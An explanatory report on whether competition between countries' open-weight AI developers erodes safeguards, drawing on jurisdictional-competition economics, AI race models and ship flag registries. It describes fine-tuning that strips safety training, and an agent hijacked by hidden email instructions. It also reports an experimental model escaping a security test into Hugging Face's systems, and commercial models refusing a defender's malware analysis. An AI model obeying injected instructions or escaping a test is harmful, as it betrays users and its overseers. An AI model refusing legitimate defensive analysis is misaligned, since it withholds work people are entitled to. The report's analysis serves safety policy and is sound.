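# Does competition between countries' open AI models weaken their safeguards?

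## What would a race to the bottom among open models look like?

An open-weight AI model, or open model, is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. Companies in China, the United States, France and elsewhere release such models. They are subject to different laws but compete for the same users, because people can freely download models from other countries. Some worry that this competition could become a race to the bottom, in which developers weaken their safeguards because each fears losing users to a laxer rival, leaving all of them with weaker safeguards than they would jointly prefer. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from causing or assisting harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or testing it before release.

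### Weights, downloads and hosted services

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy of the model. People often loosely call a model "open source" if its weights are published, but the Open Source Initiative's definition also asks for information about the training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included this information.

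A closed model stays on machines that its developer or a licensed host controls, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. A developer can offer the same model both this way and as open weights. Krywko (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model on July 17, 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot still planned to publish the weights by July 27, after which other companies could host the model on their own terms.

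A developer that releases an open model mainly gives up the ability to reverse the release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than three million downloads a month, because existing copies keep working even if the developer stops distributing the model.

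Developers can also open a model in stages. The Chinese developer Z.ai first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, so it is partly the company's description of itself.

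### Which safeguards survive a download

A system-level safeguard is a filter or monitor that the host runs around the model. Hosts screen prompts and answers, check who their customers are, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. None of these protections are part of the weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside its model, which Tse and colleagues think is worthwhile because it prevents accidents and gives honest companies something to build on, but anyone with the weights can switch it off. A company that hosts a downloaded model can also add its own protections. *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) quotes Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, as saying that safety depends more and more on "the whole system around a model", including the permissions it receives. Each host decides which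 protections to use, and an attacker who hosts his own copy will use none.

Model-level safeguards are the ones that developers train into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse requests for help with a weapon. These safeguards do come with a downloaded model, but further training (fine-tuning) can weaken them. Researchers have developed techniques to make open models resist such tampering. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an international review of the evidence, other researchers reversed those techniques by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Tse and colleagues note that an attacker can ask the model itself to generate the examples. One skilled team can also remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for others to use, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have modified specifically to disable safeguards. They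 think enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to increase the resources this takes.

The most durable protection so far is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it and an attacker has nothing to uncover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues developed this method for open models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a result in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as methods applied after training did.

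Casper and colleagues report that filtering training data works for whole scientific fields but does little to make refusals durable, and that one attempt, on gpt-oss, was ineffective. Filtering is hard to apply to hacking because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. A filtered model with a search tool can also look up the information removed from its training data.

### Whom a safeguard protects

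Some safeguards protect the model's user, such as those against agent hijacking. Suppose a firm lets an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, read its email. An attacker hijacks the agent by sending a message with hidden instructions to forward the firm's contracts, and the agent obeys. The firm that chose the model bears the loss. Other safeguards protect people who had no say in choosing the model. For example, a model's refusal to write malware protects the potential victims but doesn't benefit the customer.

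Markets may treat resistance to hijacking and refusals differently. A buyer has a selfish reason to prefer an agent that resists hijacking and may pay more for it, but refusals can drive a buyer away. Hall describes a case from the summer of 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first turned to commercial American models to investigate, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open model instead. This single incident shows that a refusal can send work to a foreign open model. However, Hugging Face was defending itself, and a better-aimed safeguard would have allowed the analysis.

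The two kinds of safeguard also differ in who wants to remove them. People who run an agent for honest purposes have no motive to strip out its resistance to hijacking, so it matters less that this resistance is easy to remove. They could still weaken it by accident, since fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can erode a model's safety training. The two kinds also overlap somewhat, because an attacker can use a hijacked agent against third parties. But competition could plausibly strengthen one kind while weakening the other, and an average over both would hide that.

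### Who releases open models

The table gives the main developers as of late 2026, with their model families or latest open models where these are well known.

| Country | Developers |
|---|---|
| China | DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), MiniMax, Xiaomi (MiMo), Tencent, Baidu (Ernie) |
| United States | Amazon (Ergo), Meta (Muse Spark Open), Reflection (Beam), Nvidia (Nemotron), OpenAI (gpt-oss), Thinking Machines Lab, Google, Microsoft |
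| France | Mistral (Mistral Large 4) |
| Switzerland | A public consortium, with a national model |

Chinese developers lead in open models, having overtaken American developers in the summer of 2025 according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open model in early December 2026, about three months behind the leading closed model and about three months ahead of Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model. Mistral Large 4 was the strongest model from outside the two countries when it appeared in October, but *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) placed it behind open models from four Chinese companies. The "laxer foreign rival" in American debate is therefore usually a Chinese model, though whether Chinese models are in fact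 laxer has to be measured.

### Two races

One possible race is among developers. A company that wants more users can train its model to refuse less, or cut testing short to release before a rival. It can also publish weights that it would otherwise have kept private. The developer then loses control of every system-level safeguard, so competition to be open can reduce protection even if refusal training stays the same.

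There is good evidence that developers face pressure to release their models openly. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) find in *Beyond DeepSeek* that the success of freely licensed models pushed other developers to open theirs. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, yet the company openly released its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Licences also loosened. DeepSeek restricted large-scale commercial use of its V3 model in December 2024, then released R1 the next month under terms that allow broad use, modification and redistribution.

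The pressure also comes from foreign competitors. The American start-up Reflection had expected to build on other Western companies' open models. According to *海外开源模型重新提速*, a Chinese article on Western open models (Chu Xingjuan 褚杏娟, 2026), Reflection's founders decided to train their own after DeepSeek V3 appeared and no Western equivalent followed. These cases concern the decision to publish, not how carefully each company tested its model first.

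The other possible race is between governments, which may cut rules to help their own developers. Even officials who don't favour weak safeguards may do this if they believe that developers facing strict rules at home will lose the market to foreign competitors. *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, makes this case against domestic rules that penalise open models. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress in September 2026 that developing more American open models was key to pushing back against China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the related point to Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable ones from malicious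 actors elsewhere.

However, governments can compete by funding developers as well as by relaxing rules. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set criteria, including safety. If that worked, competition with China would strengthen safeguards.

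Governments can race to loosen their rules without developers racing to weaken their safeguards, and vice versa. A legislature might repeal a testing requirement that its developers still meet voluntarily, while developers elsewhere drop a test that no law required. Evidence of the first race is found in laws and their enforcement, and evidence of the second in the models themselves and in system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

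### What would count as evidence

Weak safeguards alone would not show that either race is under way. A developer with no competitors might still release a model whose refusals are easy to remove, because nobody yet knows how to prevent that. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in the safety of open models and describe the research on tools for them as limited. A small company may lack the money to test thoroughly, or may judge that its model adds little danger. Tse and colleagues themselves recommend lighter checks for models well below the most capable closed ones, because a model that offers only what people can already get cheaply elsewhere adds minimal risk. Some developers knowingly accept the loss of control for the sake of research, privacy or wider access.

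Evidence of a race to the bottom has to cover a period of time. The obvious sign is that safeguards get weaker, as when a developer abandons a test it used to run or its new model complies with requests that the old one refused. A subtler sign is that safeguards stay the same while models become more capable. Agreeing to one hacking request in ten does little damage if a model can barely program, but is alarming if it can find unknown flaws in widely used software. Tse and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1 as an example, because better reasoning makes misuse more practical in a model that remains easy to trick. Attack methods improve too, so a worse score may reflect a stronger attack on an unchanged safeguard.

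For a race to the bottom between countries, developers must also be weakening their safeguards in response to a foreign rival's lax ones. More than a dozen Chinese organisations release powerful open models and compete with one another, as American companies do, so domestic rivalry could produce the same decline in safeguards. Better evidence than the decline alone would be a company's statement that it relaxed a safeguard because of a foreign release, or a pattern in which the companies most exposed to foreign open models weakened their safeguards the most.

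Some developers' safety policies include a competitor clause, which lets them relax their safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them. One non-commercial argument for such a clause is that safeguards stop few attackers when an equally capable model without them is already available. But developers can justify each new release this way by comparing it with the last one, and Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk across successive releases can add up to a large one.

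The hardest part of identifying a race to the bottom is establishing that the outcome is worse for the rivals than what they would jointly choose. In a simple example, two developers each choose between strong and weak safeguards. Each gets 3 points if both choose strong and 2 if both choose weak. If only one chooses weak, it gets 4 and its rival gets 1. Whatever its rival does, each developer does better with weak safeguards (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), so both weaken and get 2 when they could have had 3, which is a race to the bottom. If they each got 3.5 when both were weak, perhaps because both think the safeguards are useless, they would still both weaken, but they would prefer that outcome to both staying strong. An outsider would see the same behaviour in both cases.

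One way to tell these situations apart is to ask whether the rivals want a common rule, which would help them in the first case and hurt them in the second. Hall reports that American AI companies have urged governments to establish stronger safeguards. That fits the first case, but the leading American companies sell closed models and would also gain from rules that burdened open ones. Z.ai's part in a document that calls standards for open releases "urgently needed" is harder to explain by that kind of self-interest, though endorsing a voluntary framework commits a company to little.

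The companies' joint preference also leaves out harm to the public. If neither developer cares about that harm, both may prefer weak safeguards, and the public then suffers without any race between the companies. Governments are supposed to take that harm into account, so they can be caught in a race even when their developers are content with weak safeguards. In that case, the governments would have to push for a common rule themselves.

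## When does competition between jurisdictions lower standards, and when does it raise them?

The economic theory of competition between governments begins with a case where competition works well. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, Tiebout (1956) asked how a government can find out which public services people want, given that anyone who admits to wanting a service may have to pay for it. He answered that, for local services, people show what they want by where they choose to live. A family with children may pick a town that spends heavily on schools, while someone else may prefer a town with a public golf course. The more towns there are, and the more they differ, the closer each household comes to the mix of taxes and services that suits it.

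Tiebout needed seven assumptions to get this result. Households move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from and live on dividends, so no job ties them to a place. Each town has an ideal size, set by something fixed such as the length of its beach, and tries to grow or shrink towards it. Finally, one town's services neither help nor harm another town. Tiebout knew that this last assumption was often false. For example, a town suffers if its neighbour has inadequate law enforcement. He thought that large effects of this kind might call for some integration between towns.

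Users of open models can move more easily than Tiebout's households, since they only have to download another model rather than move house. However, they may know little about a model's safeguards, and someone who misuses a model can hurt people in any country. Open models therefore meet the conditions for strong competition better than towns do, but they fall further short of the conditions that make it harmless.

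### Competing for factories

Governments also compete for businesses. Oates and Schwab (1988), in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions*, modelled places that try to attract investment by setting a tax on capital and a standard for local environmental quality. A laxer standard attracts more investment, which raises wages, but residents have to breathe dirtier air. If the residents are all workers with the same interests, they vote to tax capital only enough to cover the services that businesses use. They also tighten the environmental standard until any further tightening would cost them more in wages than the cleaner air is worth to them. Oates and Schwab showed that these choices are also best for society, because the people who gain the wages bear the damage from the pollution.

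*A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (Oates, 2001) explains that the result holds only if governments are too small to affect the national market for capital, do not act strategically towards their neighbours, and can levy whatever taxes they need. If a government can tax only capital, it loses revenue whenever a factory leaves, which gives it a reason to relax its pollution rules. Large governments that respond to each other may also use lax rules to take business from their rivals. The governments that matter most for AI are few and large, and they watch each other closely, so the result is a poor guide to their behaviour.

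Oates also sorts pollution by where it does its damage. Some stays local, as with drinking water, and local governments can set their own standards for it. Most pollution harms both the place that emits it and other places, often the neighbours. In a few cases, such as carbon dioxide, a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from, so no single government controls the quality of its own environment. Oates thinks it is clear that a central authority should set the standard in these cases.

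Misuse of open models resembles the carbon dioxide case, because someone in one country can misuse weights that a developer published in another. A country's exposure depends mostly on what developers everywhere release, and its own rules affect only part of that. But while the harm from carbon dioxide depends on total emissions, an attacker needs only one suitable model, so the weakest safeguards among capable models may matter more than the average.

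### The dispute over American environmental law

The usual case for federal environmental law in the United States was that states would otherwise race to the bottom. Richard Revesz, a law professor, attacked this reasoning in 1992 and set off a long dispute. In *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (1997), he restates his argument and answers his critics. He says that states competing for factories are in effect selling the right to locate there, and that people generally welcome competition among sellers. He then relies on Oates and Schwab's model, in which competition between states maximises welfare.

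Revesz thinks strategic behaviour can leave states with rules that are too strict just as plausibly as with rules that are too lax. A firm with market power can extract a lax standard from a state, but a state with market power can impose a strict one on firms. He also doubts that a federal minimum would stop a race to the bottom if there were one. States that could no longer compete on pollution rules would compete on other regulations or on taxes, and only a federal takeover of all these decisions would prevent that.

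Revesz makes an exception for pollution that crosses state lines. A state that sends its smoke downwind keeps the jobs and tax revenue but avoids part of the damage. Bargaining between states is unlikely to fix this, because they have not agreed on who has the right to pollute whom, they have no accepted method for tracing smoke to its source, and each source affects a different set of states. Revesz considers this a compelling reason for federal rules, but he warns that badly aimed rules can make things worse. The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited how polluted the air could be in each place, and a state could meet those limits by building taller chimneys that sent its pollution further away. The country had two chimneys above 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985.

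Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, showed that Revesz and his critics were partly arguing about different things. Swire, himself one of the critics, separates whether competition makes rules laxer from whether the result is bad. On his reading, Revesz describes a race to laxity that is also a race to desirability, since relaxing the old rules would be an improvement if they were stricter than people wanted. Similarly, the fact that two AI developers both weaken their safeguards does not by itself establish that the result is bad.

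Much of the debate relied on anecdote and intuition, as Millimet (2014) complained in *Environmental Federalism*, a survey of the evidence. Some of the better evidence since then supports the critics' claim that competition makes regulation laxer. Konisky and Woods studied 35 years of state enforcement of federal rules on surface mining and air pollution. They found that states face pressure to relax enforcement when rivals are laxer but no equal pressure to tighten it when rivals are stricter, as a race to the bottom implies. States can relax enforcement without changing the law, and the finding shows that federal standards did not end the competition. It does not establish whether the weaker enforcement was undesirable.

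Separate jurisdictions can also experiment, an advantage that these models leave out. Oates, in *Environmental Federalism*, doubts that the United States would have adopted its successful 1990 scheme for trading sulphur emissions without earlier trials by state and local governments. Trials could help with AI too, because nobody yet knows which rules work. This is a reason not to treat every difference between countries' rules as a danger.

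### A worked example

Suppose two governments, A and B, each choose strict or lax rules for an industry worth 8 in total. If they choose the same rules, each gets 4. If only one is lax, it attracts 7, leaving 1 for the other. Each lax choice causes harm of 6, of which 2 falls at home, 2 on the rival and 2 on the rest of the world. The table shows each country's share of the industry minus the harm it suffers, and the total for the whole world.

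| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | A: 4, B: 4 (world: 8) | A: −1, B: 5 (world: 2) |
| A is lax | A: 5, B: −1 (world: 2) | A: 0, B: 0 (world: −4) |

If B is strict, A gets 5 from lax rules and 4 from strict ones. If B is lax, A gets 0 from lax rules and −1 from strict ones. A therefore does better with lax rules whatever B chooses, and the same is true for B. Both governments choose lax rules and get 0, although each would get 4 if both chose strict ones.

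A large outside market can reverse this. Suppose products from countries with lax rules can't be sold there, which lowers each lax country's payoff by 4. Against a strict rival, A now gets 1 from lax rules (5 minus 4) and 4 from strict ones. Against a lax rival, it gets −4 from lax rules and −1 from strict ones. A therefore does better with strict rules whichever its rival chooses.

The race also stops if all 6 of the harm falls on the country that causes it. If its rival is strict, A then gets 1 (7 minus 6) from lax rules and 4 from strict rules. If its rival is lax, A gets −2 from lax rules and 1 from strict rules. Either change could be smaller and still stop the race. In the original example a government gains only 1 by being lax, so both governments will be strict if the market penalty is more than 1, or if more than 3 of the harm, half the total, falls at home.

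Neither government takes harm to the rest of the world into account. If the full harm of 6 from each country's lax rules fell there, both governments would still choose lax rules, but each would get 4, the same as if both were strict. Neither would have a reason to propose a treaty, even though the rest of the world would lose 12. An agreement between the two main rivals can therefore be in their interest only to the extent that they are harming each other.

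Governments also make these choices more than once. If A and B choose again every year and can see each other's rules, each can offer to stay strict for as long as the other does. In the original example, a government that becomes lax first gains 1 that year but loses 4 every year after that, because its rival becomes lax too. This arrangement fails if a government cares only about the near future or can hide that it has become lax.

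### How a strict market can raise standards elsewhere

California is a real counterpart to the outside market in the example. Federal law lets it set tougher limits on car emissions than the rest of the United States, and other states may adopt California's limits but not write their own. Carmakers must meet the tougher limits to sell cars in California. Once they have paid for the engineering, they have less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere and may even welcome them, because the limits burden competitors who have not yet paid. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect. He saw something similar in Europe, where German carmakers that already built cleaner cars for the American market supported stricter European limits.

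Even opponents of such rules accept that they spread. An opinion piece published by FEE, an American free-market group, calls US state and local climate policies wrong-headed but says that California in effect sets national fuel-economy standards. The piece offers this as evidence against a race to the bottom, but it better supports the narrower claim that a race need not happen when the strict jurisdiction is also a big market. California can block the sale of cars that pollute too much, but it has much less power over a factory that moves to another state.

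Columbia law professor Anu Bradford developed a more detailed account of the European Union's case. In a 2012 article and a 2020 book, both called *The Brussels Effect*, she distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies choose to follow EU rules worldwide, from a de jure effect, in which other legislatures copy them. She lists five conditions for the de facto effect.

- Market size: the market is so valuable that companies would rather comply than leave it.
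- Regulatory capacity: the jurisdiction has the expertise to write detailed rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
- Stringent standards: the jurisdiction is willing to adopt stricter rules than others. A company that meets the strictest rules usually meets the laxer ones as well, but the reverse is not true.
- Inelastic targets: the rules attach to something that cannot easily move away. European consumers stay in Europe when the law changes, whereas investors can take their capital elsewhere.
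- Non-divisibility: the company finds it impractical to make a separate version for the strict market. The obstacle may be legal, technical or simply the cost of running two production lines.

The fourth condition explains how the same government can be pushed to lower some standards yet succeed in raising others. The governments in Oates and Schwab's model compete for capital, which can leave, while California and the EU regulate sales to customers who mostly stay. The fifth condition is often the easiest for a company to escape. If it can cheaply sell a strict version in Europe and a lax one elsewhere, European rules protect only Europeans. In response to European privacy law, the best-known test of the theory, some companies have extended its protections worldwide and others have limited them to Europe.

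### Five questions for any case

The theory and the example suggest five questions to ask about any industry in which jurisdictions compete.

1. Who chooses the jurisdiction? Tiebout's residents choose for themselves and live with the result. A shipowner who picks a flag, or a manager who picks the state whose law will govern the company, also chooses for other people, and jurisdictions that want the business have to please the person choosing. With open models, the developer chooses where to work and the user chooses whose model to download.

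2. Who bears the harm? A government has a selfish reason to be strict when enough of the harm falls at home, and a reason to seek a treaty when the harm falls on its rival. Harm to anyone else gives it neither.

3. Can people see the quality? Buyers will pay more for a safer product only if they can recognise it. Governments need to see quality too, since they cannot respond to a rival's broken promise if they do not know about it.

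4. Can a strict market exclude the product? California can refuse to register a car and a port can detain a ship. A file that anyone can copy is harder to stop at a border, although a government can still act against companies that host it or use it openly.

5. Can a higher authority step in? American states have Congress above them, and members of the EU have given its institutions power to make common rules. China and the United States have no such authority above them and would need to agree on a treaty. Revesz's tall chimneys are a reminder that the authority also has to regulate the harm that crosses the border.

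These factors can offset one another. In the example, both governments set strict standards when the market was big enough, even though most of the harm fell abroad.

### Models of AI races

In most formal models of AI races, the racers are developers, and a disaster would harm them too. This gives them a selfish reason to be careful, but that reason is much weaker for ordinary misuse. A criminal who uses an open AI model to write malware harms strangers, possibly without reducing the developer's profits.

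*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents an early model in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus s wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also have a level of enmity e, which is 0 if they do not mind who succeeds and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

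If n teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1. With μ and enmity e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2 and the chance is 80%. Two teams with half as much enmity choose full safety. If two teams with full enmity can see each other's capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team with a narrow lead cuts safety to protect it. Only the winner's safety matters in this model, so it fits open models imperfectly, because many releases coexist and an attacker can choose among them.

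Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about knowledge. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance their capabilities, from 0 (standstill) to 1 (full speed), and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed g, below 1. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

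The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise in a single number, the effective hazard. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and cannot keep to the pace of safety knowledge. If it is above (1 − g)α, keeping to that pace is an equilibrium, but permanent racing by both firms is not, because at least one would gain by changing course. Between these thresholds, either can happen. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The gap between them is (1 − g)β, where β measures how much a rival's progress hurts a firm. The more it hurts, the wider the range in which the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

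In that middle range, both firms would prefer to go slowly together, but neither can make this happen alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival that never slows down gets a payoff of 0.345 by racing and 0.340 by pausing for a while. Hidden progress makes cooperation harder. If a firm sees its rival's advances only after a delay, a cheat can build a lead before anyone responds, and in much of the middle range the firms can keep to a slow pace only if the delay is short. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, so they can use knowledge of their rivals' progress only to decide how hard to race. Countries and AI companies choose repeatedly, which is a reason to prefer Fudenberg and Koh's later model on this point. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

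Tan's *The Suicide Region* models the two countries directly and reaches a less hopeful conclusion. If a catastrophe would hit both countries whichever one caused it, the harm does not affect either country's choice between going first and going second. Both therefore deploy early, unless something makes the country that deploys a dangerous system bear more of the harm itself.

Adding competitors can also lower safety standards. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the industry's resources, they put more into speed, and the AI that results is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching their goal to leave them worse off on average. In an account published by her employer, the Harris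 School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such firms may sincerely support common rules, because the rules would relieve the pressure on all of them.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Being behind drove people to the unsafe choice. Companies have lawyers, customers and regulators, which the participants did not, but if the pattern carries over, safeguards are most at risk at trailing developers.

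In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of the problem comes from competition. In his model, labs choose how much computing power to put into making their AI more capable. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. In his main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, an assumption he takes from another group's scenario. A common limit on research would stretch this to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6%. If he starts from 25% instead, the limit reduces it to about 4%.

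In Gan's model, a lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the cumulative hazard, his measure of total danger, by a large enough percentage. When N labs race, the required cut is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. For three labs the required cut is 8.3%, compared with 0.25% under a common limit. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the 8.3%. Another 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, and the remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

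If only one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common limit, the other two slow only partly, and the risk falls by only 27% as much as it would if the limit applied to all three. In Gan's model, requiring every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power makes the labs race faster, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%.

Gan's most surprising result is that if every lab published its findings about capabilities immediately, the labs would slow to the pace of the common limit without anyone imposing it. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab would also bear all the danger that its own research added, because its findings would advance everyone's models. Gan warns that real releases fall short of this because they come late, labs keep some research private, and the findings also reach foreign rivals, which his model leaves out.

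Open-weight releases are even further from Gan's ideal. They contain a finished AI model rather than the research behind it, so a developer can publish weights and still keep a lead in research. Gan's model also differs in the danger it covers, which is that developers lose control of an AI. It omits the danger that a stranger downloads an AI model and misuses it, which openness makes worse.

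## What happened to ship safety once owners could choose their flag?

Every merchant ship must register with a country, known as its flag state. International law then treats the ship as part of that country's territory, and the flag state's rules on safety, labour and pollution apply on board (Vuillemey, 2020, *Evading Corporate Responsibilities*). The flag state should survey the ship, certify that it meets the treaties the country has joined, check the officers' qualifications and investigate accidents. International law also calls for a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag, but lawyers disagree about what that means.

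A closed registry accepts only ships owned by the country's nationals, while an open registry accepts foreign owners who pay a fee and meet a few conditions. A Greek company's ship can therefore be registered in Liberia without ever visiting the country or employing a Liberian. Critics call open registries flags of convenience. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), a union body that has campaigned against them since 1948, publishes the best-known list of them.

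American owners began moving ships to Panama in the 1920s, and Liberia opened a rival registry in 1948 with American help. In *Evolution of the deep-sea fleet that supports Canada's international trade*, a Statistics Canada paper, O'Keefe writes that such registries offer tax exemptions, few limits on hiring foreign crews, and relaxed enforcement of safety standards. Some offered discounts on their fees, and one registered ships over the internet without seeing them. Private companies in the United States run the registries of Liberia and the Marshall Islands. The owner chooses the flag and the registry earns the fee, but an oil spill may reach the coast of a country that had no part in the deal. In theory, these conditions encourage registries to compete for owners by lowering safety standards.

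Owners moved to open registries in large numbers. Vuillemey calculates that these registries had 49% of the world's oil tanker tonnage by 1980, apparently because owners were reacting to big spills such as that of the *Torrey Canyon* in 1967. The open registries' share of container ships rose from 20% in 1980 to 82% in 2019. At the start of 2026, the three largest registries, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, together had about 45% of the world fleet's carrying capacity, according to *Maritime and other transport*, a statistical page from the United Nations trade body UNCTAD.

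Denmark, Norway, France and Britain, all traditional shipping countries, each set up a second registry with lower taxes and more operating freedom to compete with open registries, as Butt, Johnson and colleagues describe in *15 Years of Shipping Accidents*, a review for the conservation group WWF. Seafarers' Rights International's *History and role of the Flag State* adds that some governments also relaxed the crewing and labour rules of their main registries. Open registries therefore did push stricter governments to loosen their labour rules.

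### The early safety record

Ships under some open registries were much more likely to sink than British or French ships. Paffett (1977), in *Safety at sea and related research*, compared losses from 1967 to 1975 as a percentage of the tonnage at risk. Cyprus lost 1.96%, Panama 1.11% and Liberia 0.46%, against 0.11% for Britain and 0.09% for France. But Greece, a traditional shipping country, lost 0.90%, about twice Liberia's rate.

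Paffett doubted that the ships themselves explained much of the gap, because reputable surveyors had approved most of them, even in the worst fleets. He blamed the way owners ran the ships, and low standards of officer training and inspection. He also noticed that accidents were starting to hurt people unconnected with the ship. The sinking of an ordinary cargo ship had mostly hurt its crew, owner and insurers, but a Liberian tanker that exploded in Los Angeles harbour broke windows up to 21 miles away. The worldwide loss rate had fallen for decades until the 1950s and then stopped improving.

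The gap lasted into the 1990s. O'Keefe found that from 1985 to 1999 flags of convenience lost ships at twice the rate of traditional maritime countries, and tonnage at three times the rate. Loss rates varied widely by flag. Malta lost ships at 4.9 times the traditional rate and Cyprus at 3.2 times, while Liberia's rate was no higher than the traditional one. Part of the gap may reflect which ships moved. A study of British owners cited by O'Keefe found that they tended to move their older and larger ships abroad.

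Alderton and Winchester (2002), in *Flag states and safety*, found a similar pattern in 3,194 accidents to cargo ships between 1997 and 1999. They divided each country's accidents by the size of its fleet and averaged the rates over the three years. Flags of convenience had higher accident rates than national registries, and the newer, faster-growing ones were the most likely to have poor records. Older open registries seemed to be tightening their requirements, while new entrants attracted owners by promising not to tighten theirs. The ITF paid for the research, but O'Keefe, who worked for a government statistics office, found the same wide spread among open registries.

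Over the fifteen years O'Keefe studied, flags of convenience increased their share of world tonnage from 28% to 51%, while the world's loss rate fell from 4.0 ships per thousand in 1985 to 2.3 in 1999. The move to riskier flags should have raised the loss rate if nothing else had changed, so something else must have improved safety by more than the change of flags reduced it.

### Ports begin to inspect

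In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-registered tanker belonging to an American oil company, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of crude oil. Several western European governments had just agreed to check living and working conditions on visiting ships. The spill created pressure to check safety and pollution as well. In 1982 fourteen European countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, a voluntary agreement to coordinate inspections of foreign ships in their ports. It now has 27 member countries (Paris MoU, 2026), and other regions have set up similar bodies.

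Inspecting foreign ships in this way is called port state control. It works because a country has full authority over its own ports, whatever flag a visiting ship flies. An inspector who finds serious defects can detain the ship until the owner repairs them. In the inspection records Vuillemey collected for 1,715 large ships, the average detention lasted only 2.2 days. But a detention disrupts the ship's schedule, and because authorities usually publish it, other ports may become more suspicious of the ship.

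Acting together also reduced the risk that a port with strict inspections would lose traffic to a more lenient neighbour. Under the Memorandum, all members commit to inspecting ships and share their results, so an owner gains less by diverting a ship to the next country.

A registry can still attract owners by staying out of the treaties on ship safety, but it cannot exempt their ships in Paris MoU ports by arguing that it never signed. Under the Memorandum, inspectors give ships from countries that have not signed a treaty no more favourable treatment than ships from countries that have.

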